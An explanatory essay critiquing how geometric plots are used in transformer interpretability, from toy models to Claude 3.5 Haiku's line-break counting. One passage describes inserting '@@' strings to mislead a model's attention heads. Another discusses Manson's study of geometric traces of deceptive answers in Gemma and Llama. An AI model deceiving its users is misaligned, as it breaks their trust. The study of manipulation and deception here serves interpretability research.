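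The quiz's one question about the MLP layer asked why a transformer needs it after attention. That learning objective was the only one without its own interactive element, and both quiz scores and self-rated understanding were comparatively low for it. This fits the idea that interaction helps, but the topic may just be harder.

A 2020 study examined how data scientists use two tools for explaining models. The models predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One tool was for models simple enough to read directly, and plotted their parts. The other, SHAP, gave each input a share of the credit for a prediction. The researchers planted six problems in the data and asked 11 data scientists questions that could reveal them. For example, they changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four people identified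 this problem. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing to deploy it as the others, and few voiced suspicion. Only 5.6% of all participants could accurately say what the score axis meant in charts of single predictions, and 1.9% could for the other two kinds of chart.

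Interpretability researchers usually make their own plots, so they may read them better, but the charts in this study were much simpler than a projection of a residual stream. Neither study tested whether geometric pictures help people understand normalisation or predict what a network will do.

### A transformer with two coordinates

A picture can show a transformer completely if the transformer is small enough. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained one with d = 2, so every vector in its residual stream can be plotted as a point on a page. It has one layer, one attention head with two-dimensional queries and keys, and an MLP with 32 ReLU neurons, for a total of about 250 parameters.

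The vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. After a plus sign, the model must output the most recent even number, and anywhere else any token is allowed. For 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, the right answer is 6. The model sees at most eight tokens at a time. Mahajne and Moldwin trained it on 2,000 sequences for 20,000 steps, which took 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop. The error rate after plus signs stayed near 90% for about 7,500 steps, even as the overall loss fell, and then dropped to nearly zero. The model first learned how common each token was and how to tell the plus sign from the numbers.

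They read a six-step algorithm off the plots:

1. The model adds a vector for the token to a vector for its position. The even numbers are spread out, the odd numbers are bunched together, and the plus sign is far from both. The position vectors form a ladder in order.
2. The query matrix sends the plus signs to a tight group, away from the numbers' queries.
3. The keys of even numbers score higher with these queries than the keys of odd numbers, and later positions score higher than earlier ones.
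4. The head's output at a plus sign is therefore almost a copy of the value vector of the most recent even number.
5. Adding this output to the plus sign's own vector moves it into one of six zones, one for each even number.
6. The MLP layer and the unembedding give that zone's number the highest probability.

The account of attention is unusually complete because the plots show all 96 possible pairs of token and position. The account of the MLP layer is less complete, although that layer holds about two thirds of the parameters. Mahajne and Moldwin map which token scores highest at each point of the plane, but don't explain how the neurons produce the resulting zones. Without normalisation, the 32 neurons divide the plane into at most 529 linear regions, by the formula for R(n, k) given earlier, so the regions can be drawn exactly.

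They also acknowledge that they trained only one model, from one random seed, so they don't know which parts of the arrangement another run would repeat. They add that models with more layers and heads would be harder to interpret in this way. The evidence for the algorithm consists of attention scores and one worked sequence. Moving a key to a new place and checking whether the answer changes as predicted would be a stronger test. There are only about 430 million possible eight-token inputs, so a computer could check the algorithm on all of them.

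The model has no normalisation layer, and LayerNorm would break it. As shown earlier, LayerNorm has only two possible outputs when d = 2, ignoring ε. If the model normalised its final vector, as GPT-2 does, it could output only two sets of probabilities, but the task has six answers. Normalising only the attention layer's input would also break it, because with the rest of the sequence fixed, changing the last even number could only switch the head's output between two values.

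RMSNorm would keep the vector's angle, so the six answers could occupy six arcs of a circle. A version with LayerNorm would need d = 3 for its outputs to form a circle. A drawing of the plane containing this circle would still be complete if every layer and the unembedding took normalised vectors as input, because nothing in the model could then use the component along the all-ones direction.

### Counting characters in a large model

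Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it must compute how many characters the line already contains, compare that number with the usual width, and determine whether the next word fits.

The residual vectors after layer 2 were averaged for each count from 1 to 150. In a principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, six directions accounted for 95% of the variance between these averages. Plotted along the first three directions, the averages form a curve like a helix.

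The helix alone is weak evidence that the model uses the curve. The researchers built a toy model of vectors arranged in a circle, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest, and reducing them to five dimensions by PCA also produced a rippled curve. This happens because the principal components are always waves when the similarity between two vectors on such a circle depends only on how far apart they are. A wavy curve therefore shows only that nearby counts have similar vectors.

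The interventions provide better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues removed the counting directions at one early layer and compared the result with removing the same number of random directions. The loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break. They then took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the average vector for that count with the average for another count. Changing only the six-dimensional part changed whether the model predicted a line break.

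The same plots helped explain an attention head that detects the end of a line. Directions for the current count and the line width are only weakly aligned in the residual stream, with cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. After the head's query and key matrices act on them, the similarity between a count and a slightly larger width is almost 1. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. One of these heads would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, but several heads with different offsets can distinguish them. Gurnee and colleagues write that finding the first head let them correctly predict there would be others.

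They also used the mechanism to mislead the model. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting it into ordinary text drew those heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. The few that substantially disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code.

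This case also gives a reason normalisation can favour curved representations. If the model stored the count along a straight line, normalisation would bend the line into an arc of less than 180 degrees, however long the line was. For 150 counts, that leaves about 1.2 degrees between neighbours on average, and less near the ends if the points are evenly spaced. A curve that winds through six dimensions can be much longer on the sphere. Gurnee and colleagues make this argument in an aside and don't test it by changing the normalisation.

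A linear probe, a common test, would have missed the curve. It predicted the count from the residual stream with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit, even though the counts don't lie on a line. The researchers began with such probes and made little progress until they looked at sparse features.

The account of how the model decides to break a line is less complete. Near the end of the model, the directions for the number of characters left in the line and for the length of the next word are almost perpendicular, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary identified line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Gurnee and colleagues say there must be further complexity they couldn't see, for example in how the model handles words of several tokens.

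A model can match an intended geometry more closely and still perform worse. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares ways of training small sets of added weights on the line-breaking task. Training on the task itself gave an average error of 4.6 characters, while training towards an idealised helix gave 7.3. The helix-trained model had the larger error even though it matched the intended geometry better over the full range of counts, with an R² of 0.34 against 0.19.

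### Animations between layers

Conjecture's animations of its small networks move each point in a straight line from its position at one layer to its position at the next. The network computes only the positions at the two ends, so the frames in between can show events that never happen.

If a layer only rotates a flat picture by 90 degrees, an animation that moves each point in a straight line to its new position will show the picture shrinking to 71% of its original size at the halfway point. If the rotation is 180 degrees, every point passes through the origin at the same moment, so the data seem to collapse and expand again, even though a rotation loses no information.

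Even the end frames depend partly on an arbitrary choice. In Conjecture's networks, reversing the signs of a hidden layer's weights and biases, and of the next layer's weights, leaves the network computing the same function. The two changes cancel because normalising −x gives the negative of normalising x. But the animation then shows the hidden points on the opposite side of the origin. The order and direction of movement in such an animation are therefore poor evidence about how the network works. Whether two groups of points overlap at a layer is better evidence, since changing signs or rotating the space can't alter that.

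### Projections to two dimensions

A projection can place distant points on top of each other. A randomly chosen plane in 768 dimensions preserves, on average, only about 0.26% of the squared distance between two points. PCA chooses the plane that preserves the most variance, but a feature that affects the model's output may vary little and barely show up in the plot. A large component that no later layer uses can also dominate the plot.

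Other methods, such as UMAP and t-SNE, bend the space to try to keep each point's neighbours close, so the sizes of the gaps between clusters on their maps have no fixed meaning. The Laguerre Autoencoder, described earlier, distorts the cells of the output layer for a similar reason.

One remedy is to use projections for display only. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) treat each prompt's path through the layers of GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B as a curve. They use the full vectors to calculate how long each curve is and how sharply it turns. The curves for reasoning and analogy prompts turned by 0.71 to 0.83 radians per layer on average, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for prompts that differed only in wording. They report that the effects disappeared when they shuffled the order of the layers or used untrained weights.

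The plots by Pandey and colleagues should be read more cautiously than their measurements. They fit PCA and UMAP to the vectors before the first block, then apply the same transformation to every later layer. This keeps the axes fixed, but it barely shows movement along directions in which the initial vectors vary little. They write that using the same transformation makes the plotted paths reflect actual distances, which isn't true after UMAP.

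For most prompts, Pandey and colleagues average the vectors over all positions. The prompts have only 5 to 15 tokens, so GPT-2's unusually long first-token vectors could dominate the average. Part of a curve's shape might then reflect the first token instead of the prompt's meaning. Repeating the analysis without the first token would test this.

### Shapes that random data also make

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent concepts as vectors in the unembedding space, which they whiten before computing angles. In Gemma-2B, they reported that the vector for "animal" was perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", as their theory predicts for a concept and one of its subtypes. They also reported that the categories of animals formed the corners of a simplex, a shape like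 a triangle or tetrahedron.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, published in 2025, repeats the analysis with five categories made of unrelated objects. These categories also formed a simplex and gave similar right angles. The patterns appeared even with a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

Any four points that aren't in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, so the shape alone is not evidence about meaning. Plots of the words themselves can also look convincing by accident. Each of 100 random vectors in 2,048 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the group's average, because it contributed to that average, but typically only about 0.02 with the average of another random group. If a plot uses these averages as its corners, each random group will therefore lean towards its own corner. Plotting words that weren't used to compute the averages removes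 this effect.

The right angles have a similar explanation. Suppose that whitening has made all the token vectors perpendicular and of length 1, and that each concept's vector is the average of its tokens. Let an invented concept contain tokens a, b and c, and a subtype contain only a. The dot product of the concept with its subtype is 1/3, and so is the dot product of the concept with itself. The concept is therefore exactly perpendicular to the difference between them. This holds for any way of grouping the tokens, however meaningless. (The paper uses sums instead of averages in its own example. With sums, the two dot products are 1 and 3, so the right angle disappears.)

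Real vocabularies have far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors exactly perpendicular. The argument then holds only approximately.

In the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier post with the same criticism, one of the original paper's authors agreed that the first experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new ones. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors, the right angles remained, as the argument above predicts, because the subtype's tokens were still among the concept's tokens. They then estimated the two vectors from separate sets of tokens, and the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. This is reasonable evidence that the model's geometry reflects the hierarchy, although the original plots couldn't show it.

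The reply also found a fault in a plot that the critics had presented as showing that "joy" and "sadness" are perpendicular. The plot did not use an estimate of the vector for "joy". When the author estimated both vectors from the critics' own word lists, their cosine similarity was 0.22.

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that sparse-autoencoder features that tend to be active together also lie much closer together in space than a random arrangement would predict.

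### Drawing vectors before or after normalisation

Plotting normalised vectors instead of raw ones can reverse which points look close together. The points (3, 4) and (30, 40) are 45 apart, but RMSNorm maps them to the same point. The points (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are only 0.14 apart, but RMSNorm maps them to points 2 apart.

In *Curved Inference II*, Manson (2025) uses raw vectors to study whether deceptive answers leave a geometric trace in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. Manson argues that layer normalisation obscures the path of the residual stream by rescaling and centring it at every step. But in both models the stream itself stays unnormalised, and the RMSNorm they use doesn't centre vectors.

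Raw vectors are the right choice for studying how much each layer adds to the stream, but they are a poor guide to what the next layer receives. Manson measures the size of each step by how much it would change the logits, but leaves out the final normalisation. If a layer doubled the length of the vector without changing its direction, the measured step would be large, even though the final probabilities in an RMSNorm model would stay the same. Normalised vectors don't show that a layer's output turns a long vector less than a short one.

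The main measure in Manson's paper adds up the sizes of the steps and the bends between them. It differed between types of response in both Llama and Gemma, but some of the evidence is weak. Three other language models labelled each response, and Manson repeated the tests on those where all three agreed, 201 of 500 for Llama and 293 of 500 for Gemma. Manson highlights a p-value that fell from 0.555 to 0.048 after this filtering. Because Manson tested several prompt strategies on two models, one result just below 0.05 could easily be chance.

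The choice also affects some of Pandey and colleagues' measurements. To see whether related prompts converge, they subtract the average distance within a category from the average distance between categories. As defined, this difference doubles if every vector doubles in length, so it can rise with depth just because residual stream vectors get longer. Dividing one distance by the other would avoid the problem.

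### Checks for a visual finding

Suppose a plot of a trained model shows a normalisation layer folding a temperature scale, so that "very hot" and "very cold" prompts land close together and ordinary temperatures land elsewhere. Four checks would show whether this is a fold that the model uses.

The first check is a random baseline. One should choose the plotting directions using half of the prompts and plot the other half, then repeat the procedure with shuffled temperature labels and with an untrained model of the same design. If the groups still meet in the repeated plots, the method is producing the pattern.

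The second is to use several seeds. Models trained from different seeds may store temperature in different directions, just as the three Pythia models had different massive coordinates, so one should look for the same fold in each model rather than the same coordinates.

The third is an intervention. If normalisation brings the two groups together, freezing the scale at a constant for these prompts should separate them again, because they lie at different distances along nearly the same ray. Freezing the scale for unrelated prompts would show how much damage the change does in general. Testing whether the model uses the fold would also require moving a vector from one group's position to another's and checking whether the output changes as expected.

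The last is a prediction on new inputs, made before looking at them. In the idealised fold with a shift of 2, the readings −1 and 1 land on the same point, and so do −0.8 and 0. A model that merges the first pair but not the second isn't performing that fold, even if the plot of the extremes looks right.
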